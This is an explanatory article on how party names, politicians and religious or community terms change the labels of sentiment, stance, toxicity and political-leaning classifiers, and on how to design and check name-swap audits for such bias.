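# Political and religious bias in opinion classifiers: how party names, politicians and community terms change predictions, and how to audit for it

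## What opinion classifiers do and how a name comes to affect them

An opinion classifier is a computer model that labels the opinion in a text as, for example, positive or negative, for or against, hateful or harmless, or left or right. Political scientists use them on parliamentary debates and news archives too large for people to read, and online platforms use them to find abusive posts. Most current classifiers are language models, which learn to predict words from very large collections of text and in doing so learn a lot about parties, politicians and religious communities.

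Because of that background knowledge, changing only the party's name in a sentence about a tax proposal may change the label. An auditor has to find out how often this happens, whether the change is an error, and whether it distorts results on real text. The answers depend first on which task the classifier performs.

### Five tasks and one sentence

Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, a guide for political scientists, offers the sentence "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" Its tone is positive and its position on Trump is negative. The same sentence also gets different answers on the other tasks that an audit may meet:

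| Task | Question | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Is the emotional tone positive or negative? | Positive |
| Sentiment towards a target (Trump) | What feeling does the text express about Trump? | Negative |
| Stance (target: Joe Biden) | Is the writer for or against Biden? | Probably for |
| Toxicity or hate speech | Does the text abuse someone, or attack a group for its identity? | No |
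| Political leaning | Does the text, or its writer, lean left or right? | Probably left |

The target is the person, party, group or issue that the opinion concerns. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) explains that in stance detection the researcher picks the target in advance, and the text need not mention it. The sentence above doesn't mention Biden, so the label depends on an inference from one name to another. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives a similar example, a tweet that attacks Mitt Romney and therefore probably favours Barack Obama. The writer might dislike both men, so the label records only the more probable stance.

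Stance also differs from sentiment towards the same target. Burnham defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition, so "I'm voting for Joe Biden" expresses a stance without expressing any feeling. According to *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), stance can also concern an event, whereas targeted sentiment usually concerns an entity or an aspect of one.

The usual stance labels are "favour", "against" and "neither". "Neither" means that the text gives no information about the writer's position, and *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) warns against treating it as neutrality. So if an auditor changes a name and the label moves from "neither" to "against", the new name has led the classifier to infer a stance that the rest of the text did not contain.

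Political leaning is the most loosely defined of the five tasks. A Republican critic of Trump could have written Burnham's sentence. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter* that even words with no emotional charge can carry a partisan signal. For example, American writers who use "pro-life" and those who use "pro-choice" tend to be on opposite political sides. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025), which draws on 12 labelled datasets, concludes that it is hard to train a model to recognise leaning in topics and kinds of text outside its training data.

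### Fine-tuned and zero-shot classifiers, scores and thresholds

A fine-tuned classifier is a model trained further on examples that people have labelled for the task, such as tweets marked for or against a candidate. Burnham puts the minimum at 1,000 to 2,000 examples per topic. A zero-shot classifier needs no labelled examples. Instead, the researcher gives a general language model a written description of the task. Burnham also describes a zero-shot method based on entailment, in which the researcher supplies a statement such as "The author supports Trump" and the model estimates whether a reader would infer it from the text.

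In *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, Puschmann and Meyer (2026) compared these methods on German news. On the easy task of separating political from non-political articles, a small fine-tuned model reached 91% accuracy and GPT-4o 89%. On stance towards climate policies and protest groups, the best general language model reached 76%, the fine-tuned one 62% and the entailment model 50%. However, the fine-tuned model had little training data for stance, because the whole dataset held only 264 paragraphs, far below Burnham's minimum.

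A classifier usually derives its label from a score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on hate speech by applying a threshold of 0.5 to the probability each assigned to "hate". At that threshold, Qwen3-4B caught 24% of the hateful texts about Muslims and Gemma 3 27B caught 69%. Most of this difference comes from where the models' scores fall relative to 0.5. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly drawn hateful text scores above a randomly drawn harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The two models' AUCs were much closer, at 0.56 and 0.64.

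Whether a name changes the final label also depends on the threshold. In a swap test, an auditor changes only a name or community term and compares the outputs. Name sensitivity is the size of the change. If the threshold is 0.5, a name that moves a score from 0.48 to 0.53 flips the label, while one that moves it from 0.70 to 0.90 does not, even though its effect on the score is larger.

*Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (Iakovlev, 2026) measures hostility between parties in Britain, Hungary and Italy. A language model finds each passage where a speaker mentions another political actor and scores the speaker's attitude to that actor. A score for the whole speech would mix that attitude with the mood of the debate, since a grim speech about hospital waiting lists need not be hostile to anyone. But every passage the method scores refers to a political actor, so if the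 model rates mentions of one party too negatively, the error will look like hostility towards that party.

In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). They trained a neural network on those ratings and used it to score 408,464 episodes from six American stations. Any effect of names on GPT-4o's ratings could carry over to the network. The researchers checked the ratings against human coders and repeated the main analyses with four other models of differing political leanings. This protects well against the quirks of one model, but less well against a bias that all five share.

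### How a name acquires weight

A name can come to affect a classifier's predictions through the text a language model is first trained on, lopsided labels in the task data, and the beliefs of the people who labelled that data. Lopsided labels are the easiest to illustrate with numbers, because a very simple classifier is enough to show their effect.

A bag-of-words model ignores grammar and word order and records only which words a text contains. Logistic regression gives each word a weight $w$, adds the weights of the words present to a baseline $b$, and turns the sum into a probability:

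$$z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. Let $p$ be the probability that a sentence is *not* negative, so a sentence is labelled "negative" when $p$ is below 0.5. Suppose there are 275 training sentences in which only two words matter, "failed" and the name of the invented Larch Party.

| The sentence contains | Not negative | Negative |
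|---|---|---|
| neither word | 60 | 40 |
| "Larch" only | 20 | 40 |
| "failed" only | 10 | 40 |
| both words | 5 | 60 |

With neither word, the odds of "not negative" are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which gives $b = \ln 1.5 = 0.41$. "Larch" cuts the odds to a third, so its weight is $-\ln 3 = -1.10$. "Failed" cuts them to a sixth, so its weight is $-\ln 6 = -1.79$. These weights reproduce all four rows of the table exactly.

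In the new sentence "The Larch Party meets on Tuesday", only "Larch" has a weight, so $z = 0.41 - 1.10 = -0.69$, $p = 0.33$, and the model labels the sentence "negative". Replacing "Larch" with "Elm", a name absent from the training data, raises $p$ to 0.60 and changes the label to "not negative", although both sentences only report a meeting. If the party "failed to meet on Tuesday", $p$ is 0.08 for Larch and 0.20 for Elm, so the name still changes the score, but the model labels both sentences "negative".

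A classifier can learn to associate a party's name with negative opinion even if every training sentence is labelled correctly. For example, the training sentences might all date from a month in which the Larch Party's treasurer was on trial.

Labels in real datasets are also skewed by target. *Relative Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Pretrained Stance Bias in Stance Detection* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for SemEval-2016, a widely used set of tweets with stance labels. Of its 689 training tweets about Hillary Clinton, 393 are against, 118 in favour and 178 neutral. A program that ignored the tweets and always guessed each target's most common training label would get 827 of the 1,249 test tweets right, or 66%. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022) reports 67% for the same method on its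 test set, about the same as a trained language model. A classifier can therefore score fairly well while relying heavily on the target's name.

Language models have associations with names before they are trained on any labelled examples. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) studied this in early models. Given only the word "Donald", the largest GPT-2 model assigned a 71% probability to "Trump" as the next word. After "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was still 34%. The researchers also had the model complete "[name] is a" for Donald and many other first names. A sentiment analyser gave the Donald texts an average negativity of 0.55, compared with 0.33 across all names. An older model trained on fiction seldom linked first names to people in the news, which suggests that the associations come from the training text.

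Later training can preserve such associations or largely remove them. Shwartz and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions, then swapped the two names in each test passage. The swap changed 9.8% of one model's answers on average, and 34.6% when one of the names was Hillary. After fine-tuning on a different dataset, the average fell to 2.5%, perhaps because that dataset contains many names that don't refer to anyone in particular.

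For newer models, the evidence on pretraining concerns policy issues more than names. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and found 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with those of the models at r = 0.88. This correlation does not show that hostile coverage of a particular party lowers the scores of sentences that mention it, but it makes such an effect more plausible.

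What people know about political parties can also affect how they label training text. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which coders were more likely to read a sentence as supporting immigration if they believed a left-wing party had written it. A classifier trained on such labels learns the coders' expectations along with the content.

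Plisiecki and colleagues suspected this in their own Polish sentiment model, which scored the bare names of 24 politicians from 42.3 to 56.6 on a 100-point scale. Party membership explained 49% of the variation, while the average sentiment of the training texts that mentioned each politician explained only 17.5%. Lopsided labels therefore seemed to be the lesser cause, and the team pointed to the annotators. This argument by elimination rests on 22 data points, and associations from pretraining could produce the same pattern. When the team removed the texts that mentioned these politicians and retrained the model, the gap between the ruling party and the largest opposition group shrank from 5.8 points to 1.6. The labelled texts clearly contributed to the gap, but this test can't separate the effect of real hostility in the texts from that of the annotators' reactions, because it removed both.

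A classifier's type limits where an auditor needs to look. A bag-of-words model has no pretraining, so the weights it gives names come entirely from labelled data. All three influences can affect a fine-tuned language model. A zero-shot classifier has no labelled examples for its task, but skewed labels may still affect it because general training often includes traditional labelling exercises. This was true of one of the models that Ceron and colleagues examined.

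### A partisan direction inside a language model

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for party affiliation in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Each of the model's 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers as it processes a text. At every layer, Tam trained a logistic regression to predict the author's party from these numbers. At layer 18, a single direction in the space of these numbers separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that the model holds more partisan information than its answers reveal.

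Tam then pushed the activity along that direction while the model wrote, and this changed the text. The model continued "Medicare for All would…" with a promise of universal coverage when pushed to the left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text.

The result suggests that a classifier built on this model has a strong partisan signal available when it assigns a label, and that a party's name could plausibly activate it. Tam did not test this. The experiments steered generated text in one model and included no name swaps and no sentiment, stance or hate-speech labels. The direction might also reflect topics and style more than names. A direct test would swap names with the direction intact and again with it removed, then check whether labels flipped less often after the removal.

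### Three meanings of "political bias"

Researchers use "political bias" to refer to a model's own answers to political questions, its name sensitivity, or its group error gap, which is a difference in error rates between texts about or by different groups. People often treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

Questionnaires measure the model's own answers. Debevc and colleagues used the Political Compass, a set of 62 propositions, and found that the larger models lean left and libertarian, although the position shifted with the language and wording of the prompt. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, tested name sensitivity instead by putting 1,319 politicians' names into the same 450 sentences and comparing the sentiment labels. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary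 Voting Records* (2026) measures both separately, by testing how a model would vote on parliamentary motions and how its answer shifts when a party's name accompanies the motion.

Measuring a group error gap requires human-labelled text, and the gap can exist without any name sensitivity. A hate-speech classifier might treat every community's name identically and still miss more attacks on one community, because those attacks use coded insults that it does not recognise.

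*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) provides the best evidence that a model's opinions predict its errors. In a controlled experiment, it trained copies of one model on different partisan texts, fine-tuned them all on the same hate-speech data, and compared the results by identity group. Debevc and colleagues cite the paper as tracing political bias from training data into hate-speech detectors.

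Their own results are less clear-cut. They told models to adopt political roles, which moved one model's economic position, on a scale from −10 to +10, from −2.7 to +6.9 or −7.4 depending on the role. In hate-speech detection, the average score varied across roles and wordings with a standard deviation of at most 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy varied more by target group, with AUC averaged over the eight models ranging from 0.57 for hate against women to 0.69 for hate against LGBTQ+ people. In a separate sentiment task with 30 topics, left, right, libertarian and authoritarian roles all lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points.

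These findings do not refute the 2023 experiment. A role in a prompt is a much lighter intervention than further training, and the 0.13 comes from scores pooled over all target groups, so opposite effects on different groups could cancel out. Debevc and colleagues have also not yet correlated the models' questionnaire positions with their accuracy for each group. For now, a left-leaning questionnaire result gives an auditor a reason to run a swap test and check error rates on labelled text, but it cannot replace either check.

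## Deciding when a name should not change the answer

A swap test can show that a classifier's output depends on a name, but not that the dependence is a mistake. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". So the auditor has to decide what shouldn't matter, preferably before seeing any results, because it is easy to find an excuse for a changed label afterwards.

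### When the words settle the label

The case for ignoring names is strongest for sentences like "I hate Katy Perry". Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, argue that a general sentiment classifier should score it the same as "I hate Taylor Swift". They put four singers' names into this sentence and ran each version through a sentiment model and a toxicity model. On a scale from −1 to +1, the sentiment model scored Rihanna's version the most negative (−0.60) and Katy Perry's the least (−0.10). The toxicity model rated Rihanna's version the least toxic of the four. Only the name changed, so these differences can only come from what the models had learned about the names.

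Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, apply the same principle where a name carries relevant information. They accept that a model may be right to expect more urgent humanitarian need in a country at war, but argue that a specific report should override that expectation. Their example is the template "Following weeks of blocked aid deliveries, conditions in areas governed by X deteriorated." In their view, the label should be "high urgency" whether X is Sweden or Sudan, and a model that rates Sweden lower is giving its background knowledge more weight than the text.

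The principle is sound, but the template is a weaker example than it appears. "Deteriorated" means that something got worse but doesn't indicate how bad it became, so a reader who knows both countries could reasonably think that people in Sudan are now in greater danger. A sentence reporting that half the population had no food would leave much less room for that inference. An auditor can check whether the other words determine the label by replacing the name with a blank and asking several people to label the sentence. If they agree, the classifier doesn't need the name, and a prediction that changes with the name is an error.

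### When the name is part of the evidence

Prabhakaran and colleagues also give a counterexample to their own rule. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores because the opinion comes entirely from the name, and nobody could label the sentence if the name were left blank.

A speaker's party can also clarify a vague statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, discuss the sentence "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants," which might mean better housing if a left-wing party says it and deportation if a right-wing party does. They conclude that party cues can improve labels if the model's associations with the parties are correct, but add that researchers are unlikely to know what those associations are. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*,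 found signs that human coders also rely on party labels when a statement is ambiguous.

A swap can also change whom the opinion is about. One example in Burnham's guide is the sentence "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" If the classifier labels stance towards Biden, replacing "Trump" with "Biden" changes the correct label from "probably for" to "against". If the auditor instead makes the target the person named in each version, the label should be "against" both times.

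### Three things a label can measure

Much of the disagreement about names comes from people measuring different things. A label can record the opinion that the words express, the opinion that the author holds, or how readers will take the text. The speaker's party has a different role in each case:

| What the label measures | Should the speaker's party affect it? | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
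| Opinion expressed in the words | No. If the words are unclear, the label should be "unclear" | Labels from people who can't see the party |
| Opinion held by the author | Yes, mostly when the words are vague | The author's own answer, for example in a survey |
| Readers' reaction | Yes, as much as it affects real readers | Reactions of readers who can see the party |

These three can differ in practice. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared the stances annotators inferred from 1,129 people's tweets with the same people's survey answers on four targets. The annotators found most of the people who held a position, but they also assigned positions to some people who had not reported them. Some mismatches arose because people's opinions had changed between the tweet and the survey, or because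 the two measured slightly different things. Others were errors by annotators or respondents.

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, found a similar gap for emotions. Social media users labelled the emotion in their own posts, which combined text with images, and three readers then guessed each author's label. On F1, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, individual readers scored 0.47 against the author and 0.57 against one another. A majority vote of the readers reached only 0.48 against the author. Adding annotators therefore gives a steadier measure of how readers interpret a text, but may barely improve the measure of what its author meant.

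Information about the author helps when the goal is to identify the author's own opinion. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had seven language models guess whether forum users had declared themselves left or right. Adding a summary of the user's other posts raised accuracy by 17.5 to 38.5 percentage points, and the best model reached 74%. The size of this gain is hard to interpret because the models scored only 34% to 42.5% without the summary, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, and because the summaries included a guess at the user's leaning. Still, someone trying to identify an author's politics has no reason to discard such evidence.

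Readers' reactions can depend on the name even when the text is clear. According to *Labelling affects agreement with political statements of right-wing populist parties*, supporters of the AfD, a right-wing populist party in Germany, agreed more with statements that carried the party's label, while other people agreed less. A classifier that ignored the label would mispredict both groups' reactions. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) tests for this effect by showing simulated readers the same posts with no author and then under the names of three Spanish party leaders. The study measures the name effect, but the same effect would be an error in a classifier meant to identify the opinion a text expresses.

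Naming a party does not always have a large effect on how readers judge a statement. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026), in *A political spectrograph*, showed 508 Americans political statements with or without an introduction such as "A Republican says". The introduction barely changed how much people agreed with a statement or how liberal or conservative they thought it was. However, the party always matched the statement's side, so the label added little to what readers could already infer. The survey did not test how readers would respond to a liberal statement attributed to a Republican.

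For political leaning, names are often part of what the coder is judging. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that sentiment towards Democratic figures moved the perceived leaning of news articles to the left, and sentiment towards Republican figures moved it to the right, for both human experts and language models. So if an auditor replaces Clinton with Trump in an admiring article, a change in the leaning label may be correct. But the human labels aren't a neutral standard, since the experts brought their own expectations about which topics are partisan.

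The choice between measuring an author's opinion and a reader's reaction also affects later attempts to fix a classifier. The author's opinion helps cause the text, and the text causes the reader's reaction. Veitch and colleagues show that training a model to ignore an irrelevant feature requires a different method in each case.

### How far a party cue should move the answer

Suppose the aim is to infer the author's opinion, so that the party counts as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should matter. Written in odds, the rule is:

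$$\frac{P(\text{pro}\mid\text{words, party})}{P(\text{anti}\mid\text{words, party})}=\frac{P(\text{pro}\mid\text{party})}{P(\text{anti}\mid\text{party})}\times\frac{P(\text{words}\mid\text{pro})}{P(\text{words}\mid\text{anti})}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is what the party's record suggests before anyone reads the statement. The second is the strength of the words, assumed here to be the same for every party. Suppose every statement is either for or against immigration, and 20% of the Larch Party's statements are for it. The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If a statement's words are equally likely in either kind of statement, the probability that it is pro-immigration stays at 0.20. If the words are 99 times as likely in a pro-immigration statement, the odds become 0.25 × 99 = 24.75, and the probability is 24.75 / 25.75, or about 0.96.

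Now swap in the Elm Party, 80% of whose statements are pro-immigration:

| How strongly the words favour "pro" | Larch | Elm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A party cue should therefore change predictions a lot for vague texts and very little for clear ones. With a threshold of 0.5, these priors can flip the label only if the words favour one reading over the other by less than 4 to 1. A classifier that flips on clearer statements is giving the party too much weight, and its use of context does not justify the flip.

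This limit depends on the priors. If only 1% of a party's statements were pro-immigration, words favouring that reading 99 to 1 would raise its probability only to 0.50. Anyone who defends a classifier's use of party names should therefore state the assumed shares and their source. These should come from statements that coders labelled without seeing the party, since otherwise the shares may reflect the coders' expectations.

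Even a correct prior can be unfair to individuals. Take 100 Larch politicians, 20 of whom favour immigration, who each make one vague statement. The classifier gives each statement a 0.20 probability of being pro-immigration, so it labels all 100 "anti". It is right about 80 politicians and wrong about the 20 who depart from the party line. It also makes the party look unanimous, which would ruin a study of disagreement within parties. If the Larch Party changed its policy, a classifier using the old prior would be slow to detect the change in vague statements. For research that compares parties or follows them over time, it is usually safer to measure only what the words express.

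### Swaps that change an insult into a neutral remark

In hate-speech and toxicity classification, swapping one community term for another should sometimes change the score, because some terms are also used as insults. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested a model that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Both sentences are harmless, so the scores should be equal. But "That's so gay" is a common insult online, unlike "That's so straight". Equal scores for that pair would mean either missing the insult or flagging the harmless remark.

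Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs like this, where the correct labels may differ. They propose focusing swap tests on comments that people have labelled non-toxic. If a comment is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, most swaps will remove the attack, whereas a harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it mentions. There are exceptions. For example, they note that a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

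Ignoring the asymmetry can make a model miss toxic comments. When Garg and colleagues trained a model to give nearly equal scores across swaps, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals, compared with none of the 20 comments that only the new model got right. Asymmetry therefore accounts for about a third of the newly missed comments, and the other 56 have some other explanation.

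How common such pairs are depends on how the auditor makes them. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) generated pairs automatically from online comments and asked five people about each of 500 pairs. For 78.8% of these, most of the five thought the two comments deserved equal treatment in toxicity classification. A simple word list would have let through the pair that replaced "boys" with "Hindus" in "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" People often rejected this pair because naming the religion can sound mocking.

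One person's judgment is not enough to settle such cases. Dorner and colleagues collected two more opinions on 500 doubtful pairs that one person had said should be treated equally, and the majority overturned that judgment for 47% of them. They caution that their judges were mostly American crowd workers, without expertise in hate speech or a direct stake in the outcome. An audit of a classifier for Indian posts, for example, should include judges from the Hindu, Muslim and other communities that the test names.

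### A specification to write before testing

An auditor could adopt the following rules for a classifier that labels the opinion expressed in a text. The numbers of judges in these rules are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. The label records what the words express about a stated target. It does not record the author's private opinion or readers' reactions.
2. The test covers the speaker's party, politicians named in the text, and community terms. If a swap replaces the target's name, the target in the instructions changes with it.
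3. Before anyone runs the classifier, five people label each text with the name blanked out. A text is clear if at least four of them choose the same label, other than "unclear".
4. Five people, including members of the communities concerned, then read the versions with names and say whether all of them deserve the same label. If fewer than four say yes, the pair goes into a separate set, with the correct label recorded for each version.
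5. On clear texts that pass rule 4, every label flip is an error.
6. On texts that are unclear without the name and pass rule 4, the correct label is "unclear" for every name.
7. The audit reports results for clear texts, unclear texts and the separate set from rule 4 individually, along with how often the judges disagreed.

If the classifier is meant to infer the author's opinion, rules 1 and 6 change. The party may change the label on unclear texts, but by no more than Bayes' rule allows, given party shares the auditor wrote down in advance.

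## Writing the test sentences and choosing the names

A swap test needs sentences that make sense with every name on the list, and names that differ in politics or community but in little else. An invented news sentence will serve as the example at each step:

*US President Donald Trump kept his promise to repair the flooded schools.*

Suppose the classifier labels sentiment towards the person named. The correct label is "positive".

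### Four sources of sentences

**Real comments with a pronoun replaced.** Prabhakaran and colleagues searched four collections of online comments, from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness forum, for "he", "she" and related pronouns. From each collection they took 1,000 comments of at most 50 words and replaced a pronoun with a name. Searching for a name instead, such as Trump, would have returned mostly the kind of thing people write about Trump. The method keeps the slang and bad spelling that a moderation classifier has to process. However, a comment may mention several people or depend on a thread that the auditor can't see. Replacing "He" with "Angela Merkel" in "He kept his promise" also leaves a mismatched "his".

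For their 2025 study of politicians' names, Elbouanani and colleagues started from European news sentences that people had labelled for sentiment towards a named person. They kept 450 that fit any politician, 150 for each of the three labels. These sentences are a demanding test because journalists often express opinions indirectly. But the selection excludes the most specific sentences. People also labelled the sentences with the original names in place, so the auditor still has to collect labels with the name blanked out.

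**Sentences written by a model.** For their 2026 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences per task. Each request specified a label and five random keywords. The model had to put "X" where the name would go, imply the label without stating it, and avoid real places and events. This method takes little effort and produces many sentences with evenly balanced labels. However, the sentences all share one model's style, and people still need to confirm that each one fits its requested label.

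The auditor can **add a party cue to a real statement** by naming a speaker and leaving the statement unchanged, as in "A Republican politician says: 'We will repair the flooded schools.'" The study of parliamentary voting records described earlier does something similar with motions. This is the natural design for a classifier of speeches or manifestos. Each statement should appear with every party, with an invented party and with no party, so that the cue doesn't always match the statement's political side. In the survey by Sabin-Miller and colleagues, it always did. Famous manifesto lines should be avoided because the model may associate them with their real authors.

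For a classifier already in use, it is best to start with real text of the kind it will label. Generated sentences can then fill gaps, such as a shortage of positive examples.

### Removing swaps that change the facts

Putting Angela Merkel into the example gives "US President Angela Merkel kept his promise to repair the flooded schools," which has the wrong title and the wrong pronoun. If the score falls, the auditor can't tell whether the name or the errors caused it.

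The filter in the 2025 study rejects a sentence if it contains an event or role that identifies the original person, or if it mentions someone whose relationship to that person is too specific. Elbouanani and colleagues dropped a sentence that called Christine Lagarde "IMF director" and one about "Merkozy", a nickname for Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy as a pair. But they kept a sentence in which someone recommended that Mussolini and Hitler "develop closer ties", because they reasoned that the relationship could apply to other people. That sentence describes something impossible if a living politician replaces Mussolini. A stricter rule would keep a sentence only if it could have been true of everyone on the list at the time it describes.

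A small edit can sometimes make the sentence usable. Without the title, the example becomes "Donald Trump kept his promise to repair the flooded schools," which fits anyone who has run a government or a city, but not a politician who has never held office. The auditor can either leave such politicians off the list or change the sentence to "called for repairs to the flooded schools".

Other words may have to change along with the name. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, gives the example "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church." Replacing only "Christ" with "Vishnu" would put a statue of Vishnu in a church, so "church" has to become "temple". Lohia's method also changes several characteristics at once, for example turning "She is going to church" into "He is going to temple". Changing both religion and gender finds more label flips but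 doesn't show which of the two caused them, so an audit of religious terms should hold gender constant.

#### Using a language model to find implausible swaps

A language model can estimate how likely a sentence is by predicting each word from the words before it. The log-likelihood of a sentence $x$ is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

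"Merkel" is unlikely to follow "US President", so a language model gives the swapped sentence a low likelihood. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2 to score swaps in posts that mention one of 77 social groups. They kept a swap only if the new sentence was at least as likely as the original. They wanted to keep asymmetric counterfactuals, pairs whose correct labels may differ, out of a classifier's training. An earlier version of the work, *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of replacing "Muslim" with "Jew" in a hateful sentence about terrorism.

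This method has serious weaknesses as an automatic filter for an audit. When annotators chose which of two swaps better preserved the original sentence, they agreed with the filter on 63% of items, compared with 50% expected by chance. Likelihood also depends on fame. Suppose the model gives "Donald Trump" a probability of 1 in 100 at the start of a sentence and a little-known senator 1 in 10 million. The filter will reject the senator's name unless the rest of the sentence fits it 100,000 times better than it fits Trump's. Worse, the filter relies on the same kind of association that the audit is trying to detect. If the model assigns a low probability to a sentence in which a certain party's leader keeps a promise, the filter may remove the sentences that would have revealed that association.

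It is safer to use likelihood to choose which sentences people read first. To reduce the effect of fame, the auditor can take each name's log-likelihood in the test sentence and subtract its log-likelihood in a neutral sentence such as "I read about X."

#### Why people still have to read the swaps

Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, compared ways of removing references to Islam from 200 harmless online comments. Three of the researchers judged whether each new version was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same label and stayed close in meaning. Deleting the religious words produced a good version 33% of the time, with most failures due to poor fluency. Replacing them with Christian equivalents worked 84.5% of the time, and having a large language model rewrite the comment worked 62% of the time. The model's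 rewrites were nearly always fluent, but more than a quarter still referred to Islam.

Word replacement did worse on other topics, succeeding for 50% of comments about Judaism and 35% about transgender people, in samples of only 20 comments. Rewriting can also change too much. One rewrite turned a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes, changing gender as well as religion. Fryer and colleagues measured changes in toxicity scores only on the versions that passed, because bad swaps can make the changes look larger or smaller than they should.

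### Checking generated sentences against real ones

The 2026 audit relied on generated sentences for its main results, so Elbouanani and colleagues tested whether these gave the same results as real ones. They took real sentences about politicians, parties, companies and news sources, replaced each name with a placeholder, and generated a matching set. They tested the same names in both sets, which gave each name two bias scores. These scores measure how far the model's answers for a name are above or below the average for all names.

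In the main table, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. On the three political datasets, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. But this table covers only two versions of one model, Llama 3 70B. With other models, some correlations were lower, down to 0.57 on a fake-news dataset and 0.59 on stance towards politicians.

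The results support using generated sentences to find out which politicians a model tends to favour, but not to estimate how strongly it favours them. Correlation ignores the size of the effect, and so does the audit's bias score, which divides each name's deviation by the spread of scores in that sentence. If names moved scores by up to 0.20 in real sentences and only 0.02 in generated ones, the correlation could still be 1, but the real sentences would produce many more label flips.

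The real sentences were also not fully independent of the generated ones. GPT-5.1 wrote the generated set and rewrote some of the real sentences to remove details such as gender and place, so a shared style could raise the correlation. Some of the generated sentences were also flawed. One mentions "the negative sentiment echoed in remarks by Corriere della", which reveals the label and cuts off the name of an Italian newspaper. The comparison didn't cover hate speech, religious communities or full-length articles.

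An auditor who wants to use generated sentences can repeat the check on the classifier being audited, with perhaps 100 real sentences. The comparison should include the correlation, the average size of the score changes and the share of labels that flip.

### Gender versions and translations

The example still contains "his", so it needs a female version: "Angela Merkel kept her promise to repair the flooded schools." The 2025 study used male and female versions of all 450 sentences. In English, the auditor could avoid the problem by writing "kept a promise". In Russian that isn't enough, because the verb also shows gender. "Kept" is *sderzhal* for a man and *sderzhala* for a woman.

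Translation software can't choose the right gendered form if the sentence contains a placeholder instead of a name. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore inserted a clearly male or female name, such as John or Mary, translated the sentence, and then put the placeholder back. Native speakers checked the results in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Keeping the name as the subject also helps, because Russian changes the endings of many names in other positions.

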